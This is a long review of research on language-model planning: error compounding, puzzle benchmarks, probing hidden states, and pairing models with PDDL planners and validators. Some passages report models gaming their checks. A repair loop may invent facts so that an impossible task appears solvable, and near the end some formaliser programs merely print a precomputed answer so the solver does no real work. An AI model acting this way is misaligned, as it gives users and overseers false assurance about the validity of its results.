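Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$. The chance that it gets two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance that it gets $T$ steps right is

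$$P(\text{success}) = p^T$$

At $p = 0.9999$, or one error in 10,000 steps, the chance of completing 10,000 steps is $0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.368$, or about 37%. At $p = 0.999$, which is ten times as many errors per step, the chance falls to $0.999^{10000} \approx 0.000045$, or about one in 22,000.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the model is equally accurate at every step, and that it never repairs a mistake. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$ is

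$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to about 690 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. An improvement that is barely visible on a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

Errors compound especially severely in the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disc puzzles. An accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that result, and would also produce success rates of about 43% with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. With 25 attempts at each size, this would look like a sudden collapse to zero, even though the model's accuracy per move hadn't changed.

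Constant accuracy doesn't explain everything that Apple found. Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with ten. If only the number of moves mattered, the first error should have come at about the same point in both. Random word choice doesn't fully explain the errors either, because R1 failed slightly earlier, at eight discs instead of nine, when Shojaee and colleagues ran it at a setting that removes this randomness.

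### Testing execution without planning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) say that long tasks require both planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out. They argue that Apple's experiments confused the two, since a model evidently knows the plan if it begins a long Hanoi solution correctly.

To measure execution alone, the researchers used a task that required no planning. The model received a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The researchers then named one word after another, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models they tested without reasoning got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

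The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Larger models performed better with long records, but they were no better at handling wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a network trained to continue text may also continue the pattern of its past errors.

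This effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all their earlier answers were wrong. The simple formula can therefore overestimate how well a model will do if it repeats its mistakes, or underestimate it if the model notices and corrects them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, models such as DeepSeek V3 managed only a handful. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These totals somewhat overstate how many dependent steps a model can carry out, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order and in separate parts, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position created by the previous moves.

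### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system that caught errors made by the small model GPT-4.1-mini completed a much longer Hanoi solution, solving the puzzle with 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves.

Every prompt contained the method, so the model didn't have to find it. The method was the rule from the section on complexity, which alternates between moving the smallest disc and making the only legal move with another disc. The prompt also gave the previous move and the current position. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the system passed to a new call. No prompt included the full history of the puzzle, so old mistakes couldn't accumulate in the context.

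For each step, the system asked the model several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, all wrong answers agree with each other, and errors are independent, the correct answer gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

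$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, voting goes wrong about once in a billion steps. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of failure is about 0.1%. The same model without voting would make about a thousand errors.

The independence assumption mostly held. One step needed 18 rounds of voting to reach the right answer, because the model kept misreading which disc was on top of a peg.

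This result shows almost conclusively that language models can execute very long plans, at least as parts of a larger system. It also means that the reliability of a single answer is a poor guide to the reliability of an agent whose designers can break up the work and check each piece. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the division into steps, and a complete description of each position, and many real tasks don't come with these.

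### Steps that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the same approach works less well for Checker Jumping. Like Meyerson and colleagues, they put a correct strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. Most steps were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more likely, because the most common answer is wrong. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect the mistake.

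Most of these errors occurred when the models wrote down the new position, not when they chose the move. The models represented the board as a row of letters, and o4-mini would drop a red checker from a long run of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, though they didn't test this. If they are right, some of the remaining failures come from the puzzle's format.

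Their solution, LEAD, starts with several independent answers for each step. If they all agree, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it has the model continue the puzzle for eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Looking further ahead can reveal inconsistencies. Starting one move earlier can also help, because a model that fails at a hard step when it comes first sometimes gets it right in the middle of a sequence.

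With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 16% of puzzles using ordinary voting and 56% using LEAD. With 13, it solved 76% using LEAD. GPT-5.2, running at low reasoning effort, solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour. These puzzles take 323 moves, and Pushkin and Abbé estimate that each solution used over 43 million tokens, or more than 130,000 per move.

### Failures to find a plan

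Execution errors can't explain failures on puzzles that need few moves. One such puzzle is the 8-puzzle, a square frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap. No position needs more than 31 moves, and a computer can search all the reachable positions almost instantly. Researchers tested four language models on it without code or other tools. Many runs included illegal moves, so the researchers added a program that supplied only legal ones. Even with this help, none of the models solved any puzzles. They went in loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Feedback on errors had helped some of the models in other trials, but many of their successful solutions were long and roundabout.

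Neither the 8-puzzle nor River Crossing with five pairs has a rule as simple as the one for the Tower of Hanoi, so the model has to look ahead. These results suggest that the models had trouble searching for a solution as well as executing one.

Apple's results therefore have several causes:

| Failure in Apple's tests | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | Artefact: the puzzle has no solution |
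| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more discs | Artefact: the answer exceeds the token limit |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 12 discs | Mostly execution errors, plus some abbreviated answers |
| River Crossing, three to five pairs | Failure to find a valid plan, partly from misapplying the rules |
| Checker Jumping | Probably failure to find a plan |
| Blocks World | Unclear; the request for a shortest plan may have contributed |

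The entry for Checker Jumping is an inference. The models in Apple's study failed on puzzles that take a few dozen moves or fewer to solve, when they had no strategy or only an exhaustive search procedure. The models in Pushkin and Abbé's study had a good strategy and got much further before errors in copying the board made them fail. But they were also newer and handled one move at a time, so the strategy may not fully explain the difference.

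Later models have improved most clearly at execution. In the addition task, R1 managed a little over 100 steps, about a twentieth as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 also wrote the 1,729-action elevator plan described in the previous section, which is longer than a solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. The collapse Apple found at eight or nine discs therefore can't be due to a general limit on how long a plan a reasoning model can write. Progress on search is harder to judge from these puzzles, but the competition tests offer some evidence, since GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, which no simple routine can solve.

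## Tests of separate planning skills and of models' internal states

A validator can show which step of a plan failed, but not what went wrong in the model. The model may have tracked an object's location incorrectly, misinterpreted an action, or made an earlier legal move that put the goal out of reach. A single pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish these causes, so researchers have looked for them by asking models about the separate operations that planning involves and by examining the numbers inside a network as it runs.

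### The eight tasks of ACPBench Hard

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests seven of these operations across 13 planning domains, using yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A real planner has no list of options to choose from, so *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended versions and adds an eighth task. The table illustrates each task with Sussman's three blocks, where C starts on A and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The last column gives o1-preview's score on the benchmark's own questions.

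| Task | Question | Example of a correct answer | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 44% |
| Progression | What does unstacking C change? | Now true: A is clear, arm holds C. Now false: C is on A, C is clear, arm is empty | 89% |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | A is on A | 66% |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A | 12% |
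| Validation | Which step of "unstack C, pick up B" fails first? | Step 2, because the arm is full | 26% |
| Justification | Which steps of a plan are unnecessary? | Picking up B and putting it down again at the start | 46% |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true in every plan? | A is clear | 56% |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A | 80% |

The scoring program uses a planner to check the harder answers. If a model answers that a fact can never become true, the planner searches for a plan that makes it true, and finding one proves the answer wrong. If the model names a landmark, the planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal without ever making that fact true, and the answer is right if no such plan exists.

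The scores don't follow how hard each task is to compute. o1-preview found an action that shortens the remaining distance to the goal 80% of the time, although always finding one is as hard as optimal planning. It listed the possible actions correctly less than half the time, although this takes only a simple loop.

The test's design partly explains some of the low scores. An applicability answer counts only if the list is exactly right. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57%. When o1-preview named the wrong step in a validation question, it was off by one step in 86% of cases. Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens, which probably cut off much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. R1 scored 5% on applicability, compared with 21% for DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning.

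The prompts may also have left out information. In Kokel and colleagues' example question, an English description introduces trucks, airplanes and packages but doesn't list each action's preconditions. When they added the PDDL files to the prompt, V3's average over the eight tasks rose from 39% to 47%.

### Two abilities that can't replace each other

Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Monash University asked whether the uneven scores reflect one planning ability or several in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026). They used all 1,040 questions in ACPBench Hard, 130 for each task, and tested three families of open models: Qwen (0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), Gemma 4 (up to 12 billion) and Granite 3.3 (2 and 8 billion).

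Each model worked under up to three conditions: answering directly, writing out its reasoning first, or acting as an agent that could keep notes in files. The agent had separate files for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers, so it could carry out a search in writing.

To analyse the answers, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability $\theta$ for each test-taker and a difficulty $b$ for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

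$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases. The version that Huang and colleagues favour has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

If a model has a 90% chance of meeting a question's demands on the first ability and a 10% chance on the second, its chance of a correct answer is only 9%. A rival version adds the abilities together before converting them to a probability, so the strength and the weakness would cancel out and give 50%.

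The product formula predicted held-out answers clearly better than a single ability did, while the additive formula was barely better than a single ability. Adding a third and fourth ability helped little. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means knowing which actions are possible and what they change. Progression and validation depend mainly on this ability. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mainly on the second, structural enumeration, which means working out what can or must happen somewhere among all possible states.

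Larger models were better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. In a regression, operational reasoning rose by 4.34 points on the study's scale for each unit of log model size, and structural enumeration by 0.07. Written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 points and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. The note-taking agent didn't help with structure either. With Qwen3.5-27B, it got only 1% of the structurally hardest quarter of questions right, compared with about 5% for ordinary written reasoning.

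### How much of the second weakness is real

The flat line shows an estimated ability, and the raw scores are more encouraging. With written reasoning, the models averaged about 29% on both reachability and landmarks, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% on reachability and 54% on landmarks. In the statistical model, most of this improvement comes from operational reasoning, which these tasks also require. But on action reachability, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 7%. It had a far larger token limit than Kokel and colleagues' models and scored 93% on validation, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the low score.

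The second ability may also be misnamed. By the study's estimates, applicability demands more of it than reachability or landmarks do, even though listing the currently possible actions requires no search through future states. Applicability also shows one of the largest gaps between yes/no and open-ended questions. The second ability may therefore partly measure how well a model can produce an answer from scratch. The evidence that there are two abilities is also fairly thin, because the comparison of formulas fitted more than 2,000 parameters to only 27 combinations of model and condition.

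Huang and colleagues tested their interpretation by giving Qwen3.5-27B a list of reachable facts. A complete list raised its reachability score from 57% to 70%, while a partial list lowered it to 37%. When the model had to write a program to enumerate the states, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. Whenever the program enumerated the states correctly, the model's final answer was also correct.

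The researchers conclude that the model can read a full list but can't produce one. That fits the reachability results, but supplying lists didn't improve the landmark score and raised the action reachability score only from 7% to 10%. A model with a full list of reachable actions should only have to name one that isn't on it. The researchers shortened some very long lists, which may explain part of this result. Letting the model analyse its failures and try again raised its landmark score to 65%, so general-purpose help can reduce the weakness.

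One failure they describe in detail may be due to missing information in the question. In a delivery task, the agent wrongly called a possible flight impossible because it had guessed which locations were airports from where the airplane started. The delivery question that Kokel and colleagues print doesn't specify which locations are airports. If this one was worded similarly, the agent had little choice but to guess. Missing rules would also make it harder to write a correct program, but they probably don't explain most of the weakness, since adding PDDL raised V3's action-reachability score only from 5% to 9%.

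The study's main limitation is that it tested only small, open models. Huang and colleagues say that larger proprietary models may have structural abilities that theirs lack, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on whole competition tasks makes this plausible. However, a model could also write valid plans without these abilities. Planning requires finding only one path to the goal, whereas showing that an action can never happen requires ruling out every path. The simple routine for Miconic, for example, works without any reasoning about unreachable states. Models' trouble recognising impossible tasks suggests that a model can find plans without being able to tell what is impossible.

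Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on ACPBench Hard, with the PDDL in the prompt and a large token budget for reasoning, would help decide between these explanations. A high score on action reachability would suggest that only small models have this bottleneck. If the score were low, that would suggest that frontier models plan well where they can avoid reasoning about reachability, and we should expect them to struggle most in domains with dead ends, such as Sokoban.

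### Reading a model's judgement from its hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce for each token. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer to an ACPBench question was valid, and asked the models to judge the same answers. On average, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%.

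In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model wrong. The gap was widest for progression, where the probe reached 88% accuracy. It reached only about 58% for landmarks and action reachability, so a simple probe could read less correct information from the model's internal states for those skills. Huang and colleagues suggest that better prompting could help with progression, because the model already represents the right answer, but not with a skill the model lacks.

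The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers to exactly this kind of question. The models' 50% also looks low beside the study's own yes/no test, where they answered about 85% of progression questions correctly, so the way the researchers asked for a judgement may explain some of the gap. When the researchers supplied the lists of reachable facts and actions, the model corrected its mistakes about as often when the probe had been right as when the probe had been wrong.

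A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs even though the model isn't planning. The stronger test is to change the internal representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts an internal feature as planning only if the feature encodes a future word and removing the feature affects whether that word appears.

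### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The clearest evidence of an internal plan comes from a small recurrent network that isn't a language model. It learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator or search procedure. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of arrows that usually connected boxes to targets. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait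 before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's hidden state to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the player took the long route 99% of the time, compared with 28% for random edits of the same size. In levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 81% and 4%.

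These levels were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used hard levels that no greedy strategy can solve. Its probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Edits that would get a box stuck tended to fail.

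The network also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in circles before a move it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times.

The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to searching from both ends at once, based largely on examples of how the arrows develop. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network holds several plans at once and compares their value, but found none, though they have low confidence in this result. A network can thus have a plan that guides its actions without necessarily finding it the way a classical planner does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of the mechanism that builds the plan.

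### Planning ahead in language models

Most studies that look for planning in language models' internal states use rhyme, because a poet has to prepare for a line's last word to end it well. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a second network to break Claude's hidden states into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, seven words before the rhyme.

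Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line that led up to "habit". When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while Claude wrote 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a two-part definition. Forward planning means that an internal representation causes a particular later word. Backward planning means that the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They looked for both in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

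In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" rather than "a", because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model usually got this right, and the smallest ones always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that often failed. This counts as planning under the two-part definition, but only two words ahead.

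Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of planning in couplets. In the larger models, editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach. Qwen3 seems to write most of the second line and then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first. In a minority of cases, the largest model prepared a short phrase in advance, such as "in the night".

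In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared more than ten models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, on average eight tokens ahead. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in the other models, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had developed a similar test that edits hidden states, and Ma and Rui got the same result with that method.

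Only one of the three largest models used the information at the line break, although Ma and Rui's probes alone would have suggested that all three plan there. Even in Gemma, the swap shows where the model stores the rhyme, but not whether it writes towards a chosen word. Other signs of looking ahead need the same caution. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden states contain information about later tokens when a task demands it, but this is a statistical association that the paper did not test by intervention.

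Choosing a rhyme is also far simpler than tracking a changing world, so these results don't show how many steps of a PDDL plan a language model could work out internally. They are compatible with the limit of seven or eight steps that Xu and colleagues found without written reasoning.

Training may change this. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary pre-training, the model sees the correct next word after every guess, so failing to plan ahead does little harm to its performance. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own earlier choices, so planning is more useful. The Sokoban network was trained this way, but it could also keep refining one hidden state from move to move, which a standard transformer can't do.

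## Language models that hand problems to a planner or submit plans to a checker

Researchers have built systems that pair a language model with a classical planner or a validator, so the model doesn't have to do all the planning itself. *LLM+P* (2023) introduced a design in which a model translates a description of a task into PDDL, a planner solves the task, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design in which the model proposes plans and outside programs check them. Each design takes some of the work away from the model, so the results also help show which part the model was doing badly.

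### A vaccine delivery in both designs

Suppose a van and a box of vaccine are at a depot, and someone asks to have the vaccine delivered to a clinic. One road leads from the depot to a market, and another leads from the market to the clinic. The van's cooler is off and must be turned on before anyone loads the vaccine.

In the LLM+P design, the domain file contains four actions: switching on the cooler, loading, driving and unloading. Loading might look like this:

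```
(:action load
  :parameters (?place)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?place) (vaccine-at ?place)
                     (cooler-on))
  :effect (and (vaccine-in-van)
               (not (vaccine-at ?place))))
```

The problem file describes this particular delivery:

```
(:objects depot market clinic)
(:init (van-at depot) (vaccine-at depot)
       (road depot market) (road market clinic))
(:goal (vaccine-at clinic))
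```

The initial state leaves out `cooler-on` because the cooler is off. A planner such as LAMA reads both files and returns five actions: switch on the cooler, load the vaccine, drive to the market, drive to the clinic, and unload it. The language model then turns the plan into instructions for the driver.

Researchers call a model that does this kind of translation a formaliser. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDDLCoder* that the original system, LLM+P, needed a ready-made domain file and a matching example, so the model wrote only the problem file. With that help, LLM+P found optimal plans for most of its robot-planning tasks, while language models working alone found no valid plan for most of them.

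In LLM-Modulo, the checker has the PDDL files and the model has to find the plan. The exchange might go like this:

| Round | Plan from the model | Reply from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load, drive to the clinic, unload | Step 1 fails: the cooler is off |
| 2 | Switch on the cooler, load, drive to the clinic, unload | Step 3 fails: no road from the depot to the clinic |
| 3 | Switch on the cooler, load, drive to the market, drive to the clinic, unload | Valid |

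The loop ends when the plan passes every check or the budget runs out. A system can have several checkers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics. These might include the validator VAL, a simulator, and a person who knows what the customer wants.

Kambhampati and colleagues criticise systems that use language models only to translate problems for a planner, because these systems can handle only problems that the formal language can express and the planner can solve. The researchers would also have models suggest plans, fill gaps in a request, and draft domain files for people to check once before use.

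### What the guarantees cover

If the planner is sound, any plan it returns is valid for the PDDL files it received. If a complete planner finishes its search without finding a plan, the task described in those files has no solution. In LLM-Modulo, every plan the system returns has passed all the critics. But running out of rounds doesn't show that the task is unsolvable, because the model may have failed to propose a plan that works.

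Neither guarantee covers mistakes in the files. Suppose the model leaves `(cooler-on)` out of the preconditions for loading. The planner then returns four actions: load, drive to the market, drive to the clinic, unload. VAL accepts this plan because every precondition in the file holds and the vaccine ends up at the clinic. The driver can carry out the plan, but the vaccine arrives warm. The same happens if the domain file is right but the model lists `(cooler-on)` as true at the start. An LLM-Modulo checker working from either faulty file would also accept the four-action plan.

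Other mistakes are easier to notice. If the model leaves out the road from the market to the clinic, the planner reports that it can't find a plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind in a logistics task. The system sends the planner's diagnosis back to the model, which adds the missing road. *SokoBench* (2026) uses a similar loop for Sokoban puzzles, with a domain file that people wrote and checked, and stops after three failed attempts.

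Repair loops like these risk making an impossible task look solvable. If there is no road to the clinic, the correct answer is that the delivery is impossible, but a model told to make the task solvable might invent a road. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that models wrote formal goals even when the domain couldn't express the request or no plan could achieve it.

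### How much a checker helps

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo with OpenAI's first reasoning models. The table shows o1-preview's results on four of the paper's five sets of hard problems.

| Problems | Solved alone | Solved with a checker | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 Blocksworld tasks, 6 to 20 blocks | 24% | 98% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
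| 55 Sokoban puzzles | 13% | 44% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| 180 travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| 200 trips through ten cities | 4% | 16% | 4 | $131 | $535 |

Some of this gain comes from having more attempts, with a checker to pick out the one that works. If o1-preview had a 24% chance on every Blocksworld task and made seven independent attempts, it would solve about $1 - 0.76^7 \approx 85\%$ of them. Some tasks are harder than others, which makes retrying less useful, so 85% is roughly the most that retrying alone could achieve. It actually solved 98%, so the error messages probably helped. In Sokoban, the same calculation gives 61%, well above the actual 44%, so extra attempts could explain the whole gain.

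A checker helps little if the model rarely comes close to a valid plan. With a checker, the cheaper o1-mini's success rate rose from 1% to only 10% in Blocksworld, and from 11% to 13% in Sokoban. On easier problems, repeatedly checking a cheap model's plans can be cost-effective. In a meeting-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds of checking solved 97% of problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

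This loop has little practical use in Blocksworld, because a planner can use the same PDDL description that a validator needs to check plans, and it usually finds a plan in a fraction of a second. LLM-Modulo makes more sense for problems such as planning a trip, where it may be easy to write a program that checks the rules but hard to express the whole problem in PDDL.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, ran a similar loop on PlanBench for up to five rounds. The model received the errors VAL found, plus a warning if its actions seemed to be heading for the wrong goal. In ordinary Blocksworld, feedback raised GPT-4o's success rate from 55% to 70%, Claude 3.5's from 80% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1's from 94% to 100%. In Mystery Blocksworld, R1's rate rose from 43% to 66%, but GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5's rose only from zero to about 4%.

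The ordinary Blocksworld figures come from an experiment that added one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues' main table shows larger gains for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But its scores without feedback are identical to those Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2024, so the larger gains may partly reflect different prompts.

### Translations that are solvable but wrong

A planner can find a plan for a mistranslated task, so several 2026 benchmarks also measure whether the translation means the same as the text. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICAPS planning conference, Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave models a correct domain file and asked them to write the problem file. A file passed if it had no formal errors, a planner solved it, VAL accepted the plan, and a language model acting as critic found no conflict with the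 description. Each model had up to three attempts. The researchers then compared the final file with a reference file the model hadn't seen.

| Result without a solved example in the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tasks: passed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Classical tasks: equivalent to the reference | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| Tasks with time or numbers: passed | 50% | 98% | 93% |
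| Tasks with time or numbers: same as the reference except for object names | 0% | 7% | 25% |

(The classical tasks in the table come from the Planetarium benchmark.)

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 translated the classical tasks almost perfectly. The much lower scores in the last row use a stricter standard, matching a reference file, which a file can fail even if it describes the right task. In three other classical domains, GPT-5.5's exact matches rose from 67% to 98% when the prompt included one example. Many of those mismatches were therefore probably differences in convention. But Rosa and colleagues also report missing optimisation targets and incomplete numerical values, which can change the task. Nobody has worked out how many of the mismatches on tasks involving time and numbers are real errors.

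Repair sometimes made translations worse. With GPT-4.1-mini, exact matches in those three domains fell from 67% before repair to 57% after. The critic wasn't reliable either. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted misrepresented the description.

These tests are easier than most real requests. The descriptions closely follow the structure of the PDDL, and templates produced some of them directly from the reference files. A person asking for a delivery would leave out much more detail.

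### Writing the rules as well

A formaliser has a harder job when it also has to write the domain file, which contains the actions. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues created 24 new domains so that models couldn't reproduce familiar ones from memory. They gave nine models the facts and object types for each domain and asked them to write the actions. The stronger models almost always produced files that the software could read. To test whether a file had the right meaning, the researchers generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems and checked whether plans from the model's version worked in the original, and vice versa. They could run this test on 16 domains, and no model got more than five right.

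In the eight hardest domains, which needed a different test, the most common error was a version that accepted plans for the original but also accepted plans that break the original rules. The missing cooler condition has this effect.

The descriptions caused some of these failures. The best result, five out of 16, came from a test that gave the model only each action's name and parameters. A model can guess that lighting a fire requires fuel, but it can't know every condition the designer had in mind. The tests also included none of the strongest models from 2026.

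Models also have trouble with preconditions when the descriptions are fuller. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three methods for writing roughly 100 domains, again with nine models. Letting the models use error messages to correct their files raised the share of readable files from 32–65% to around 90%. But with all three methods, preconditions matched the originals less well than effects did. The researchers suggest that people usually state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit.

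Models also have trouble spotting a missing condition afterwards. In another *ALPSBench* test, they had to name a fact wrongly added to an action or removed from it. Without solved examples, they named the added fact 55% of the time and the removed fact 45% of the time.

### Running the plan in a simulator

Instead of comparing files, Laule and colleagues run each plan in a simulator whose rules the formaliser never sees. This shows directly whether the plan solves the original task. Their test has 106 tasks from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps. The table gives results for the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

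| System | Unreadable PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the simulator | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Plan, an older formaliser | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Model alone | – | – | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder is an agent that edits PDDL files and can run a syntax checker and a planner at any point. It can also request a review, in which the model reads the description and the plan in a separate call, without the PDDL, and looks for broken rules.

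The review mattered most in Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The description doesn't mention that a ring can't move while another is on top of it. Models often left this rule out of the PDDL, so the planner had the robot pull rings out from the bottom of a stack. PDDLCoder solved 40% of these tasks without the review and 93% with it. The mistake may be easier to see in a plan written as a story about rings than in a list of preconditions, but Laule and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

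Even with the review, nine of the 104 plans the planner found were wrong. Results also depended heavily on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed in the simulator.

### Formalisers that solve the problem themselves

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked at what reasoning models write before they produce the formal program. They studied 2,000 answers from three models on calendar scheduling, meeting itineraries, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. The models wrote either Python programs or formal descriptions for a solver.

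In 85% of cases, the model tried to solve the problem in its chain of thought, and these attempts took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually searched for the answer again. Such attempts were rarest when the model wrote PDDL for Blocksworld. About half of those chains of thought included them, and they made up only 4% of the text on average.

About 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. In the delivery example, a model might choose a route while reasoning and then include only the roads on that route in the program. In the worst cases, the program just printed an answer the model had already worked out, so the solver did nothing and the answer had no guarantee from it. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that just printed it was correct, compared with 32%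 of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the reasoning was right, testing the output couldn't distinguish the two kinds of program.

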